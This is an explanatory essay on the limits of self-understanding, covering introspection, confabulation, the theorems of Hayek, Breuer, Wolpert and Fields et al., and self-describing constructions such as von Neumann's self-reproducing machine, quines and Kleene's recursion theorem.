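# Whether a System Can Understand Itself by Using Itself

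## What it would mean for a system to understand itself

Self-understanding is the knowledge that a system, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, has of itself. It differs from most other knowledge because the system doing the understanding is also the thing being understood. Some philosophers and scientists think this makes self-understanding impossible, others think it only sets limits, and others think it poses no problem. Logicians have proved theorems about what a formal system can prove about itself, physicists have asked whether an observer can record its own state, and psychologists have tested how well people explain their own choices. More recently, researchers have begun to question language models, the programs behind chatbots, about their own workings.

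This worry is old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether there could be a kind of vision that sees no colour, only itself and other visions. Critias, who is defending the idea of a knowledge that knows itself, concedes that there could not. In the nineteenth century, the French philosopher Auguste Comte objected that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half thinking while the other watches. The satirist Ambrose Bierce (1911) joked about the problem in *The Devil's Dictionary*, where the mind tries to discover its own nature and fails because it has "nothing but itself to know itself with".

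### The circularity argument

Bierce's joke contains an argument, which in plain steps runs as follows:

1. When people study the mind, the mind is the object of study.
2. The mind is also the instrument with which they study it.
3. They have no other instrument.
4. Therefore they cannot understand the mind.

Dmitri (2020), in *Can you refute this argument?*, a post on an internet philosophy forum, gave nearly these steps and asked other members to refute them. One member replied that the conclusion does not follow. Dmitri agreed, but added that nothing valuable follows "in logical terms" anyway, which does not defend the argument. Lines 1 to 3 describe a situation without showing what is wrong with it. To reach line 4, the argument needs a further premise, such as that nobody can learn about an instrument by using it on itself.

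Line 3 is also weaker than it seems. In a passage that Frances Gray quotes, the psychiatrist Carl Jung wrote that science can inquire into the substance of a thing only from "an Archimedean point outside", and that the psyche has no such point because only the psyche can observe the psyche. But he limited this claim to the means then available, and allowed that the atomic physics of the future might supply such a point. There are also more ordinary candidates for an outside point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists several ways to learn about one's own mind that work equally well on other people's: psychology books, facial expressions (in a mirror), readouts of brain activity, and patterns of past behaviour.

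A mind still has to read the scan, as a defender of line 3 can point out, but a mind also has to read a photograph of a star. The scan is separate from its reader, who may find something unexpected in it. In *The Role of Reflexivity in Understanding Human Understanding*, Bartlett (1992) makes a deeper version of the defender's point, arguing that people cannot step outside their own concepts to see what lies beyond them. If that is a limit, it applies to knowledge of stars as much as to knowledge of minds. Bartlett also asks whether "limits" is the right word for a boundary that has no outside.

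The argument therefore depends mostly on the missing premise, and simple instruments are a good test of it. A ruler seems to support it. *The paradox of the self-studying brain* (Battaglia, Servajean and Friston, 2025) compares the brain that studies itself to a yardstick, which cannot measure its own length. Suppose heat has stretched a thirty-centimetre ruler. Its marks have moved apart along with the metal, so by its own marks it is still thirty centimetres long. It would give that reading whatever its true length, so the reading carries no information about its length.

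The kilogram was a real case of this. Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the unit, so its mass was exactly one kilogram no matter what happened to it. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that most of the cylinder's official copies gained mass relative to it, around 50 micrograms over a century. Comparing the cylinders could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it.

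Some instruments can be used to measure their own error. A carpenter with a spirit level of unknown error, *e*, and a shelf of unknown slope, *s*, can take a reading, turn the level end for end and read it again. The first reading is *e* + *s*. The second is *e* − *s*, because turning the level reverses the slope relative to the level but leaves the level's error unchanged. Half the sum of the two readings is *e*. UNC Charlotte defines this technique, reversal, as one that separates the errors of the reference from the measurement.

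Estler (1998), in *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure*, analyses another case. A circle is divided into *n* segments of unknown size, and each is compared with one reference angle, *r*, whose size is also unknown. The segments must add up to 360 degrees, so *n* × *r* plus the sum of the differences equals 360, which gives *r*. If four segments differ from the reference by +2, −1, 0 and +3 degrees, the reference must be 89 degrees and the segments 91, 88, 89 and 92. The method needs no calibrated angle, although the device that measures the differences has to work. Evans, Hocken and Estler, in *Self-Calibration*, survey a range of methods that give accurate measurements without an externally calibrated object.

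The missing premise is therefore false as a general rule. The ruler cannot be used to check itself because its reading does not depend on the fact in question. The level and the circle can be, because the user can change something or knows a constraint that holds regardless of the instrument's faults.

Cameras and microscopes suggest two more ways to get around the limits on self-examination. A camera cannot point at its own lens, but it can photograph itself in a mirror. The picture is indirect and shows only the casing, but it is still a picture of that camera. A microscope can also examine another of the same model. What it shows about the design will apply to both, though the scratches on the lens will not. A mind also has parts and a past. Another forum member replied to Dmitri that leg muscles can lift a foot, and that a person can think now about their state of mind a minute ago.

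Comparisons like these cannot prove that minds are more like levels than rulers. Indian philosophers had already offered opposing examples without settling the question. One version of a verse by the Buddhist monk Śāntideva, in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.17*, likens the mind, which cannot see itself, to a sword's edge, which cannot cut itself. The logician Dharmakīrti had used the example of a lamp, which lights itself up. Kobayashi (2022), in *The Lamp as an Example for Self-Awareness*, explains how a later commentator, Prajñākaragupta, tried to resolve the disagreement. He argued that the sword is the wrong model for awareness because cutting is an act upon an object and awareness is not. On his account, to be aware of a pot is for the pot to arise already "shining".

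*Perceptual Self-Consciousness and the Third Offering to the Savior* similarly treats Plato's strange example of a vision that sees no colour as a reason to look further into self-knowledge, not as proof against it. It also separates two easily confused features of the knowledge Critias defends. This knowledge is *of* itself, and it is of nothing except knowledge and its absence. Much of the example's oddity comes from the second feature, which a mind that knows about both the world and itself does not have.

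### Five things to understand

Whether a system is like the ruler or the level depends on what it is trying to find out. Suppose Ruth turned down a job at a bank for a lower-paid one at a small publisher, and a month later asks herself why. She might want to know any of five things.

Ruth may want to know her present state, such as what she now feels about the job or whether she still wants it. She may want to know her structure, meaning how her brain is built and by what procedure it weighs salary against company. (For a computer program, the structure is the program itself.) She may be asking about her future behaviour, such as whether she will stay or would choose the same way again. A forecast can change what it forecasts, so once Ruth has told herself she will leave within the year, she may start to look for reasons to go. Taken literally, her question is about what actually caused the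 choice. Any answer also raises the question of her reliability, or how far she should trust what she tells herself about such things.

A person can do well on one of these and badly on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson held that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty" but lack access to the causes of their attitudes and behaviour. In one study, researchers asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced the choice, but the shoppers appeared not to know this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded, as Von Eckhardt (2017) summarises in *Introspection, psychology of*, that people explain their own mental processes by applying an unspoken common-sense theory of what motivates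 people. Others dispute how widely this applies. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, also in Von Eckhardt's summary, worked out conditions under which people's reports of their own mental processes are reliable.

Confabulation is giving a sincere but invented account of one's own states or reasons. Ruth says she chose the publisher because she wanted more creative work, and that may be true. But she might give the same answer with the same confidence if the real cause was that the publisher rang first. In that case, her answer would not be evidence of why she chose it, just as a ruler measured against itself reads thirty centimetres whether or not it is accurate.

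Introspection is narrower than self-understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three minimum conditions for it. The process must aim at knowledge of mental states, of one's own mind only, and of what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Ruth introspects when she notices a flicker of regret, but not when she infers regret from the fact that she keeps reading the bank's job advertisements, because a friend could make the same inference. She also cannot learn by introspection alone how she will feel next year. Early visual processing is generally thought to be entirely inaccessible to introspection, and much of her structure must be too.

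Many philosophers add that introspection has to detect a state that was already there. This excludes statements about oneself that become true only because someone makes them. For example, someone who silently says "I am now saying something to myself" is right without having detected anything.

When introspection works, it gives a system privileged access, which means that being the system gives it an advantage in knowing its own states over an outsider with the same public evidence. What a system learns about itself, through introspection or otherwise, can become part of its self-model, the representation of itself that it carries and uses. Ruth's self-model includes the belief, which may be wrong, that she does not care much about money. She may have got this belief from introspection, her bank statements or her mother, and she used it when she chose the job.

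### How much, and of what

How much an argument about self-understanding can establish depends partly on whether it concerns complete or partial understanding. Battaglia and colleagues quote a result by Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin that no added monitoring component can give a system a complete representation of itself as a whole. If that is right, Ruth cannot hold a full account of her brain inside her brain, but she can still find out that she took the job to get away from her old manager. Completeness may be more achievable for some objects than for others, since a short computer program can print its own full text.

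The other distinction is between understanding this individual and understanding its kind. The first reply to Dmitri was that one person's mind can study another's, which is similar but separate. Most neuroscience and psychology works this way. Ruth could learn from it how people choose jobs without learning which influences were at work in her. Battaglia and colleagues think that going from studying others to studying oneself is hard in principle. They argue that I can check whether you are tall and then check whether I am, but I cannot measure my own brain, because a boundary seals off its inner workings. Their example is a surgeon who operates on her own motor cortex and loses the use of the hand holding the scalpel. The example works well for a part of the brain that is working on itself at that moment, but less well for a neuroscientist who lies in a scanner on Monday and studies the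 images on Tuesday.

The arguments also involve different kinds of circularity. In the first, a complete self-model is part of the system it describes, so it would have to include a model of itself, a model of that model, and so on. In the second, a claim refers to itself, as when Ruth resolves to do the opposite of whatever she predicts she will do, and so makes every prediction she announces false. In the third, Ruth can notice things about her thinking, but she can't observe the noticing while she does it. In the fourth, a faculty is used to test itself. If Ruth checks her memory by remembering how often it has been right, she relies on the faculty she is testing, which philosophers call epistemic circularity.

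### Language models as a test case

Much of the newest evidence comes from language models, which are programs that predict text. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The weights, usually billions of other numbers, determine how each layer transforms what it receives. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the predictions, and they ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that changes the weights again, for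 instance to make the model follow instructions or to give it a habit that researchers want to study.

A model's activations are the nearest thing it has to a present state, and its layers and weights make up its structure. Researchers with access to the model can record every activation, alter some of them and run the same input again. They can then compare the model's reports about itself with what happened inside it, at least where they know how to interpret the activations. Nobody can do that with Ruth. However, the training text contains a great deal about language models, so a model may correctly describe how it works while drawing only on what people have written about such models.

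## The case that no system can fully observe or represent itself

The simplest objection to complete self-understanding is that a system doesn't have enough room for it. A full account of Ruth's brain, including every connection, would have to fit into part of that brain, because she would still need the rest for everything else. Several people have tried to turn this objection into a proof, and some of them draw much wider conclusions about ordinary self-knowledge.

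### Classifying something as complex as oneself

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that a human brain can never fully explain itself. He regarded the brain as a device that classifies signals by responding in the same way to some and differently to others, both when it perceives a colour and when it forms a concept. In his view, the brain explains an event by building a model of it from classes it already has. Hayek claimed that any classifying device must be more complex than the objects it classifies. If so, no device can fully explain itself or another device of equal complexity.

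Hayek supports the claim by counting. Suppose an object can have or lack each of ten properties. A single object falls under ten classes at most, but the properties can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a device that treats every combination differently needs 1,024 responses. Hayek measures the object's complexity by the smaller number and the device's by the larger. His simplest example is a machine that sorts things by length. Each thing has only one length, but the machine needs a response for every length it might encounter. A device that classified classifying devices would need still more responses.

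Hayek thought that people could explain the principle on which the brain works, but could not explain its workings in detail. Someone may know exactly how waves form on water and still be unable to predict the shape of a particular wave. With many things, he thought, more effort turns an explanation of the principle into one of the detail. He made an exception for the brain because the obstacle there is the brain that does the explaining. Ruth could learn how brains in general weigh salary against company, but she could not work out from the physics of her own brain that it would settle on the publisher. She could not explain even that one decision in full, because Hayek held that each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so a full physical explanation of one would require a full explanation of the whole mind.

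Lewis (2017) points out that Hayek's main argument against reducing the mind to physics was computational, although Hayek could have appealed to emergence, the idea that organised wholes have properties their parts lack. His argument therefore depends on counting the different responses a device would need. The count is correct for a device that must respond differently to every possible object of some kind, so a device with a separate response for every possible brain would have to be far more complex than any one brain. Explaining one brain is a different task, and the space the explanation needs depends on how regular that brain is.

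One of Hayek's examples shows the difference. If the highest number that a calculating machine can display is 999,999,999, then 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to that total, and nearly as many add up to the total below it. Over all the totals, the machine can perform 500,000,000 squared, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷, such additions, which is more than the highest number it can display. Yet the number of additions is easy to write down, and a display that allowed powers of ten could show it. The additions follow a rule that is much shorter than a list of them. Whether brains have enough regularity of this kind is an open question, and counting their possible responses cannot answer it.

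Hayek also applies the regress of models within models to science as a whole, because a complete science of the world would have to include a model of how brains model the world. The regress follows if each model must contain the next as a separate copy. Some computer programs avoid this nesting but still contain their own full text.

Hayek denied that a mind can, unaided, derive the details of its own working from physics. Even if his argument works, it does not rule out other ways of explaining or predicting what a mind does. He allowed that a more complex brain might explain a human one. He also allowed that people who knew only the principle might build a machine that predicted what a brain would do, much as they build calculators to solve problems that nobody has solved. Ruth could read that machine's forecast of her behaviour, though she could not follow every step behind it. Hayek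 also granted that people can use their direct knowledge of their own minds to understand what they do and, to some extent, to predict it.

### An observer inside the system

Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) shows that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops by fixed laws or partly by chance. Unlike Hayek's argument, the proof does not rely on a measure of complexity, and Hayek's measure is easy to dispute.

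A system of three bits, each with a value of 0 or 1, is enough to see why. The bits are *a*, *b* and *c*, and the observer consists of *a* and *b*. The whole system has eight possible states, from 000 to 111.

Whatever the observer knows at a given moment must make some difference to the observer's own state at that moment. If it made no difference there, the knowledge would be somewhere else. The observer has only two bits, so it can be in four states, and these are the only records it can hold. Because the observer is part of the system, each state of the whole fixes one record:

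| Observer's record (*a*, *b*) | Possible states of the whole (*a*, *b*, *c*) |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 |

When the record is 00, the whole may be in state 000 or 001, and the observer is the same in either case. Any rule for reading the record gives the same answer for both states, because it starts from 00 each time. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* states the general condition that an observer cannot tell two states of the larger system apart if both leave the observer in the same state.

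The argument works without counting states, as long as the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If some law of nature forced *c* always to equal *b*, the whole system could be in only four states, and the observer could distinguish them all. Knowing that constraint would help the observer work out the rest of the system, just as knowing that a circle has 360 degrees helped with the unknown segments.

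Breuer's claim is about present states, and the example suggests why. Suppose the whole is in state 001 at noon, and a minute later some interaction copies *c* into *b*. The record changes from 00 to 01. If the noon state had been 000, the record would have stayed at 00. So at 12:01 the observer can distinguish two noon states that it could not distinguish at noon. But copying *c* erased the old value of *b*, so the noon states 001 and 011 both end with the record 01. The four possible records can still distinguish only four groups of noon states.

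If the observer instead copies *c* into a spare blank bit, *d*, it can use *a*, *b* and *d* to hold eight records, one for each of the eight noon states. It can then know the exact state of the old three-bit system at noon. But the whole system now has four bits and sixteen possible present states, which eight records can't distinguish. The noon state stays the same while the observer records it, but the present state changes because it includes whatever the observer has just written. The neuroscientist who studies Monday's scan on Tuesday therefore avoids this particular obstacle, as long as she has somewhere to store the images.

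The part of a system that an observer misses can be very small. An observer made of 999,999 bits in a million-bit system has the same problem as the observer in the table, and it lacks only one bit. (This count assumes that the observer knows its own bits just by having them. If it needed a separate part to read them, it would know less.) Outside help can supply any particular missing fact, but the limit on the total remains. A second observer can look at *c* and report its value, but the first must store the report in *a* or *b*. An incomplete view from inside can still be accurate. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* describes the partial states available to an observer as real physical states for that observer, and quotes Breuer's phrase for them, "the states in their own right".

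For quantum systems, Breuer also derives as a corollary that an observer cannot measure EPR correlations between itself and something outside it. These correlations, named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, belong to a pair of systems, and measuring either system alone does not reveal them.

More memory would shrink the gap in the three-bit example, but it would not affect the argument in Aerts (2005), *Undecidable classical properties of observers*. Aerts defines perfect observation of a yes-or-no property as giving the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. An observer studying a rock can first put itself into a state suited to the test, but an observer studying itself is also the observed thing, so it would have to give the right answer even in states in which it was not ready to perform the test. Aerts uses a diagonal argument, a proof that derives a contradiction from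 a system's claims about itself, to show that an observer has some definite properties that it cannot observe perfectly. The property used in the proof is whether the observer is in a state that lets it test some other property perfectly.

### A question that every device gets wrong

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives the same kind of proof in only a few lines. Wolpert noticed that observing, predicting and remembering have a common form. In each case, someone sets up equipment in a certain way and later gets an answer. He calls anything with this form an inference device and defines it by two functions over all possible histories of the universe.

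The setup function, *X*, gives the device's configuration in each history, including which question it is to answer. The conclusion function, *Y*, gives the device's answer in each history, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history. The definition leaves out how the device works, so it applies to a telescope with the astronomer who reads it, or a computer with the person who interprets its forecast.

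A device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity can have, some setup of the device gives the right answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history in which the device has that setup. To infer whether a lamp is on or off, for instance, a device needs one setup that always gives the right answer to "Is it on?" and another that always gives the right answer to "Is it off?"

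Now let the quantity be the device's own conclusion, *Y*. There are two questions to answer:

1. "Is your conclusion yes?" The right answer is yes when *Y* is +1 and no when *Y* is −1, so it is always equal to *Y*. The device cannot get this one wrong.
2. "Is your conclusion no?" The right answer is yes when *Y* is −1 and no when *Y* is +1, so it is always equal to −*Y*. The device's answer is *Y*. To be right it would need *Y* = −*Y*, which is false for both +1 and −1.

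No setup gives the right answer to the second question, so no device infers its own conclusion. Since the argument assumed nothing about the device, every device fails to infer at least one quantity.

Wolpert also gives a physical version, in which a computer makes a prediction at one o'clock in a universe without chance. Each state the universe could be in at one o'clock with the computer's display showing yes leads, by the laws of physics, to a particular state at two o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe at two o'clock will be outside this set of later states. It will be outside the set exactly when the display shows no, so either answer is wrong. A faster computer would also fail, as would one that could do things no ordinary computer can, or one with the correct answer written into its program beforehand. Wolpert says that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think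 that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

The device has no guarantee of answering every question correctly. Wolpert describes his definition as a worst-case one, in which a malicious demon may choose the question. A device that answered every question about its wiring and temperature correctly, and failed only on its own current answer, would still be subject to the theorem. The difficulty is also specific to the device, since Wolpert shows that for any quantity, some possible device infers it. If Ruth has to say whether her next word will be "no", she cannot give a correct yes-or-no answer, but a friend who knows her well may easily do so.

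Wolpert proved that "No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other," in the sense of weak inference just defined. This limits how far two devices, or two halves of one mind, could make up for each other's blind spots. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

To see why, suppose the two devices could infer each other. The first would have a setup for answering "Is the other's conclusion yes?", in which its answer always matched the second's. The second would have a setup for answering "Is the other's conclusion no?", in which its answer was always the opposite of the first's. If the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups, and the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

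One of the two may still infer the other, so a monitor can be right about all the conclusions of the part it watches, as long as that part cannot do the same in return. Wolpert stresses that the condition on setups is essential, and that devices which constrain each other's setups can sometimes infer each other. Different regions of one brain constantly influence each other, so showing that the theorem applies to them would take further argument.

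### Adding monitors

Battaglia and colleagues relied on a result from *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) for their claim about monitoring. The result concerns what a finite physical system can find out about its own means of observation. The proof uses quantum theory, but the idea doesn't require it.

A system receives information only through its boundary with its surroundings, and that boundary carries a limited number of bits. Bits mean nothing without a standard of comparison, such as a metre stick for lengths, and a system must contain any standard it uses in some physical form. An instrument is such a built-in standard together with the machinery that applies it. Each instrument reads some of the bits at the boundary, but in every case of interest, building it takes more bits than it can read.

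Their Theorem 1 lists what a system cannot determine by using one of its instruments:

- how large that instrument is, how many bits it reads, or what it would do with every possible input;
- the same facts about any other instrument in the system;
- the size or full behaviour of any instrument in a different system.

The last clause applies the third point to two components of one system. Neither component can determine the size or full behaviour of the other's instruments, for three reasons. An instrument can't read enough bits to count its own parts, and it can't access all the bits that another instrument reads. At least part of what happens inside another system also lies behind that system's boundary.

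The first of these reasons is a much stronger argument against a system counting its parts by inspection than against it knowing how many it has. An instrument that reads ten bits and has 300 parts cannot inspect all 300 at once. But the number 300 takes only nine bits to write in binary, so ten bits are enough to hold the correct answer if it comes from somewhere else.

The theorem applies to monitoring layers because a monitor is one more component. A monitor added to a machine has its own instruments, and it cannot determine their size or full behaviour any more than the rest of the machine could. A second monitor watching the first has the same problem. The three-bit system behaved similarly when it acquired a spare bit. Fields and colleagues conclude that a system will always be able to receive some inputs that its models cannot predict, however many layers it has. They compare this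 with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which concerns truths that a formal system cannot prove. They add that a system that reached perfect prediction would be so entangled with its surroundings that the two would no longer count as physically separate.

This is a limit on completeness. A monitor that reports a rising temperature or a failing part can be right each time, even if nobody is monitoring the monitor. Fields and colleagues consider, among other examples, the immune system, which represents the body only negatively, by attacking what it recognises as foreign and leaving everything else alone. This representation is plainly useful, although it supports no conclusions about how the body will behave, and they find no conflict between it and their theorem.

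Fields and colleagues support their theorem with two older results. The first, by Edward Moore, is about closed boxes that can be tested only by feeding in inputs and recording outputs. No finite series of finite-precision tests can establish what function such a box carries out. A box that has doubled a thousand numbers in a row might do something else with the next one. This limit applies to vending machines as well as minds, yet people learn what vending machines do. Moore's result also assumes that the tester knows nothing about the inside of the box. If the tester knows that a box has two switches, one lamp and no memory, four trials are enough to establish everything it can do.

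The second is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Fields and colleagues take it to mean that a system could not in general work out what one of its instruments does, even if it had the instrument's program. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the output 7 for at least one input. For any such property, no single procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't rule out knowledge of a particular program, and a system trying to understand itself has only one program to understand. A one-line program that prints 7 and stops clearly gives the output 7, and people have proved much more than this about much longer programs.

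Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory, whereas Theorem 1 concerns finite systems. Suppose a program has only *k* bits of memory, including the record of its current position, and receives no further input. It can be in at most 2ᵏ states, so if it has run for 2ᵏ steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. A checker with enough time and a counter can therefore always determine whether the program stops. The counter needs about *k* bits beyond the *k* bits the program uses, so the program could not run this check on itself within its own memory. That limit comes from the shortage of memory discussed earlier, not from Rice's theorem.

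### From incomplete to invented

Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and every other system. Saying that self-knowledge is invented is a much stronger claim than saying it is incomplete. The claim would apply to Ruth's belief that she wanted more creative work, and perhaps even to her belief that she is tired.

Their own account of the theorem claims less. They say that it allows systems to have models of themselves, and that a monitoring component can use a model of another component to influence it. They think it rules out building such a model from the system's own observations, or testing it against them. The remaining models must be rules of thumb, which the system can learn only "under environmental supervision". That condition still allows a large amount of knowledge. Ruth, for example, knows her blood type because a laboratory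 told her. Nobody would call this knowledge confabulation, even though she did not discover it by looking inward, cannot check it that way, and has learned only a tiny part of the truth about her body.

The theorem also applies to outside observers. Under its third clause, no system can determine the full behaviour of another system's instruments, and Fields and colleagues themselves say that models of oneself face the same restrictions as models of anything else. If those restrictions made self-knowledge confabulatory, they would do the same to a physiologist's knowledge of the eye or an engineer's knowledge of a camera. The theorem therefore can't show that self-knowledge is invented unless all knowledge of physical systems is invented too, and singling out self-knowledge would require a separate argument.

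Besides the theorem, Fields and colleagues cite psychological evidence, including the work of Nisbett and Wilson. But Nisbett and Wilson doubted only people's accounts of their reasons, not their reports of current sensations. A limit that applies equally to every physical system cannot explain why people do well on one kind of question about themselves and badly on another. The evidence that people invent reasons also does not depend on the theorem.

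Fields and colleagues' argument about artificial neural networks has the same gap. They expect networks to invent explanations of their own behaviour, as people do, because no network has full access either to the computation it is explaining or to the one that produces the explanation. But an explanation can be accurate without full access, as when a network correctly identifies which of two inputs changed its answer. They also argue that no network can represent to itself whether it is in training. Their reasoning applies to the network they describe, whose units do no processing while training adjusts the connections between them, but not to a network that receives one input in training and a different one afterwards. The input then indicates whether the network is in training, and the network can use that information without having observed anything about its own construction.

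## The case that a system can hold a complete description of itself

Royce's *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* gives a famous illustration of the regress of models within models. He imagined levelling a patch of ground in England and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The map is now part of England's surface, so it has to show itself. The smaller map inside it has to show itself too, so there can be no last map. Royce wrote that an observer who found a last one would know at once that the map was imperfect.

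Suppose a straight road is 100 kilometres long, and a one-tenth-scale map of it lies along the road from kilometre 50 to kilometre 60. The map of the map runs from 55 to 56, the next from 55.5 to 55.6, and the series converges on the point 55.555... In practice the series soon has to stop. Osher Map Library's *(Dis)Proof of the map at 1:1?* describes Bourton-on-the-Water, an English village that contains a one-ninth-scale model of itself. At that ratio a nine-metre house is one metre tall in the model, 11 centimetres in a model of the model, and just over one centimetre in the next.

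Royce connected the map with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection. A collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of just a part of it, as the whole numbers can be with the even numbers. No finite collection can be paired this way. A brain or a computer has finitely many parts, so it can't contain a smaller region with a separate counterpart for every part of the whole.

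The regress depends on that requirement for separate counterparts. A mapmaker can avoid it by writing, in the spot where the map itself would appear, "A copy of this whole map, including this note, goes here at one-tenth scale." Anyone with the map can use this short note to work out every smaller map in the series.

### A machine that builds a copy of itself

The mathematician John von Neumann faced a similar regress when he asked whether a machine could build another machine just like itself. A builder seems to need a plan of its product as well as the tools to make it, so it ought to be more complex than anything it builds. Hayek's claim about classifying devices has the same form. When von Neumann laid out his machines on a grid, the plan of a machine that filled *N* squares took up at least 2*N* + 12 squares, so the plan could not fit inside the machine.

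The solution that von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, proposed uses three devices:

- *A* builds any machine from a written description of it.
- *B* copies any written description without interpreting it.
- *C* controls the other two. It makes *A* build the machine described, makes *B* copy the description, attaches the copy to the new machine and releases it.

Together the three devices make up a machine, *D*. Someone writes a description of *D* and attaches it to the machine. When the machine runs, *A* builds another *D*, *B* copies the description, and *C* attaches the copy to the new *D*. The product is another *D* with a description of *D* attached, exactly like the original.

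The description covers *D* but not itself. It doesn't have to cover itself because the machine uses it twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. *From Idea to Reality* credits this double use with preventing the regress. Von Neumann noted that "no vicious circle is involved", because *D* exists before its description does, and attaching the description leaves *D* unchanged. He also concluded that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

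Von Neumann used a written description because a working machine is hard to inspect. Examining a part means stimulating it and watching how it reacts, which may set off other parts and change the machine, whereas reading a description leaves it unchanged. He suspected that a machine that tried to write its own description by examining itself would run into logical paradoxes, but that may have been too pessimistic. Szangolies (2021), in *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality*, mentions a 1977 design by Laing that starts with a description of only one component, an analyser that can produce descriptions of other patterns.

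### A program that prints its own text

The same trick works in a two-line computer program. The obvious approach of nesting print commands fails because the output is always one layer short, however many layers the programmer adds. The command `print("hello")` prints *hello*, not the command. Wrapping it in another, `print('print("hello")')`, prints the inner command but not the outer one.

An instruction in English can do better:

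*Write this twice, the second time in quotes: "Write this twice, the second time in quotes:"*

Anyone who obeys it writes the quoted phrase once without quotation marks and once with them, and so reproduces the whole instruction. University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives a version in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`, in which `%r` marks a gap for a piece of quoted text, `\n` is a line break and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The output starts with `s = `, continues with the quoted template, and ends with `print(s % s)` on a new line, so it matches the whole program character for character. Programmers call such programs quines, after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine.

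A program can also do more with its own text than print it. Szangolies gives a longer quine that stores its own text, counts the characters and checks for a question mark. If it finds one, it prints a prediction that it will produce a copy of itself, and then does so. Otherwise it prints a prediction that it won't. The prediction is always correct because the same check determines both the prediction and the behaviour.

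### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is possible for every task a program can carry out on a text. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, dates the result to 1938. Let *T* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program, and perhaps some further input *w*. It might count the characters, translate the text into another language or look for errors. Kleene's recursion theorem states that some program *R* carries out *T* on *R*'s own text. If ⟨*R*⟩ is the text of *R*, then

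*R*(*w*) = *T*(⟨*R*⟩, *w*) for every input *w*.

The proof builds *R* out of three pieces that run in order, *A*, *B* and *T*. It relies on the fact that, for any text, a machine can write a program whose only job is to print that text. Swarthmore College's *The Recursion Theorem* (2020) sketches a proof along these lines:

1. Write *B* so that it takes whatever text it finds, works out the program that would print that text, and puts this program in front of it.
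2. Write *A* so that it prints the text of *B* followed by the text of *T*.
3. Run the three pieces. *A* prints the text of *B* and *T*. *B* works out which program would print this, and the answer is *A*. It puts the text of *A* in front, so the memory now holds the text of *A*, *B* and *T* together, which is the text of *R*. Then *T* gets to work on it.

The construction is not circular, because *A* contains the text of *B*, while *B* reconstructs the text of *A* from what *A* printed. *R* contains *T* once as working code and once as quoted text, so for a long *T*, *R* can be only about twice as long as *T*.

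Course notes from the University of Toronto use the theorem to compute factorials. Given the number 3, the program fetches its own text, runs that text on 2 and multiplies the result by 3. The run on 2 works the same way, and so on down to 0, where the program returns 1. The final result is 6. A program that has its own text can also do the opposite of whatever someone predicts from that text, and many diagonal arguments are based on this.

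Kleene's theorem guarantees that, for each task, some program performs that task on its own text. It does not give an existing program, or a brain, access to a description of itself. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch envied him for working with machines that came with a blueprint. Psychiatrists, McCulloch said, had no blueprint and did not know exactly what their machine was supposed to do.

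### What the text covers

These constructions don't conflict with Breuer's theorem, which concerns a system's present state. A program's text stays fixed while the program runs, but its state changes. When the two-line program reaches its second line, the computer's memory holds the template, a record of which line comes next and some half-finished output, but the printed text doesn't describe that state.

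A quine also doesn't observe anything. If someone adds a space to the second line, `print(s  % s)`, the program still prints the old second line, without the extra space, because its output comes from the template. The description is correct because a programmer made it correct, and the program, like the heat-stretched ruler, cannot detect when that changes.

A system lacks room for a description of itself only when the description is as long as the system. A million bits of memory that are all zero can be described in five words, "a million bits, all zero". Most states of a million-bit memory have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible states. A system in one of those states would have to keep its full description somewhere else, as von Neumann's machine keeps its plan in an attached part.

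How complete a description is also depends on what counts as part of the system. Szangolies points out that a quine is an inert string of symbols until other software runs it, whereas von Neumann's machine includes its own builder. The two lines of Python don't describe how Python works or the chip it runs on. Even von Neumann's machine needs a supply of loose parts, which its description doesn't have to explain.

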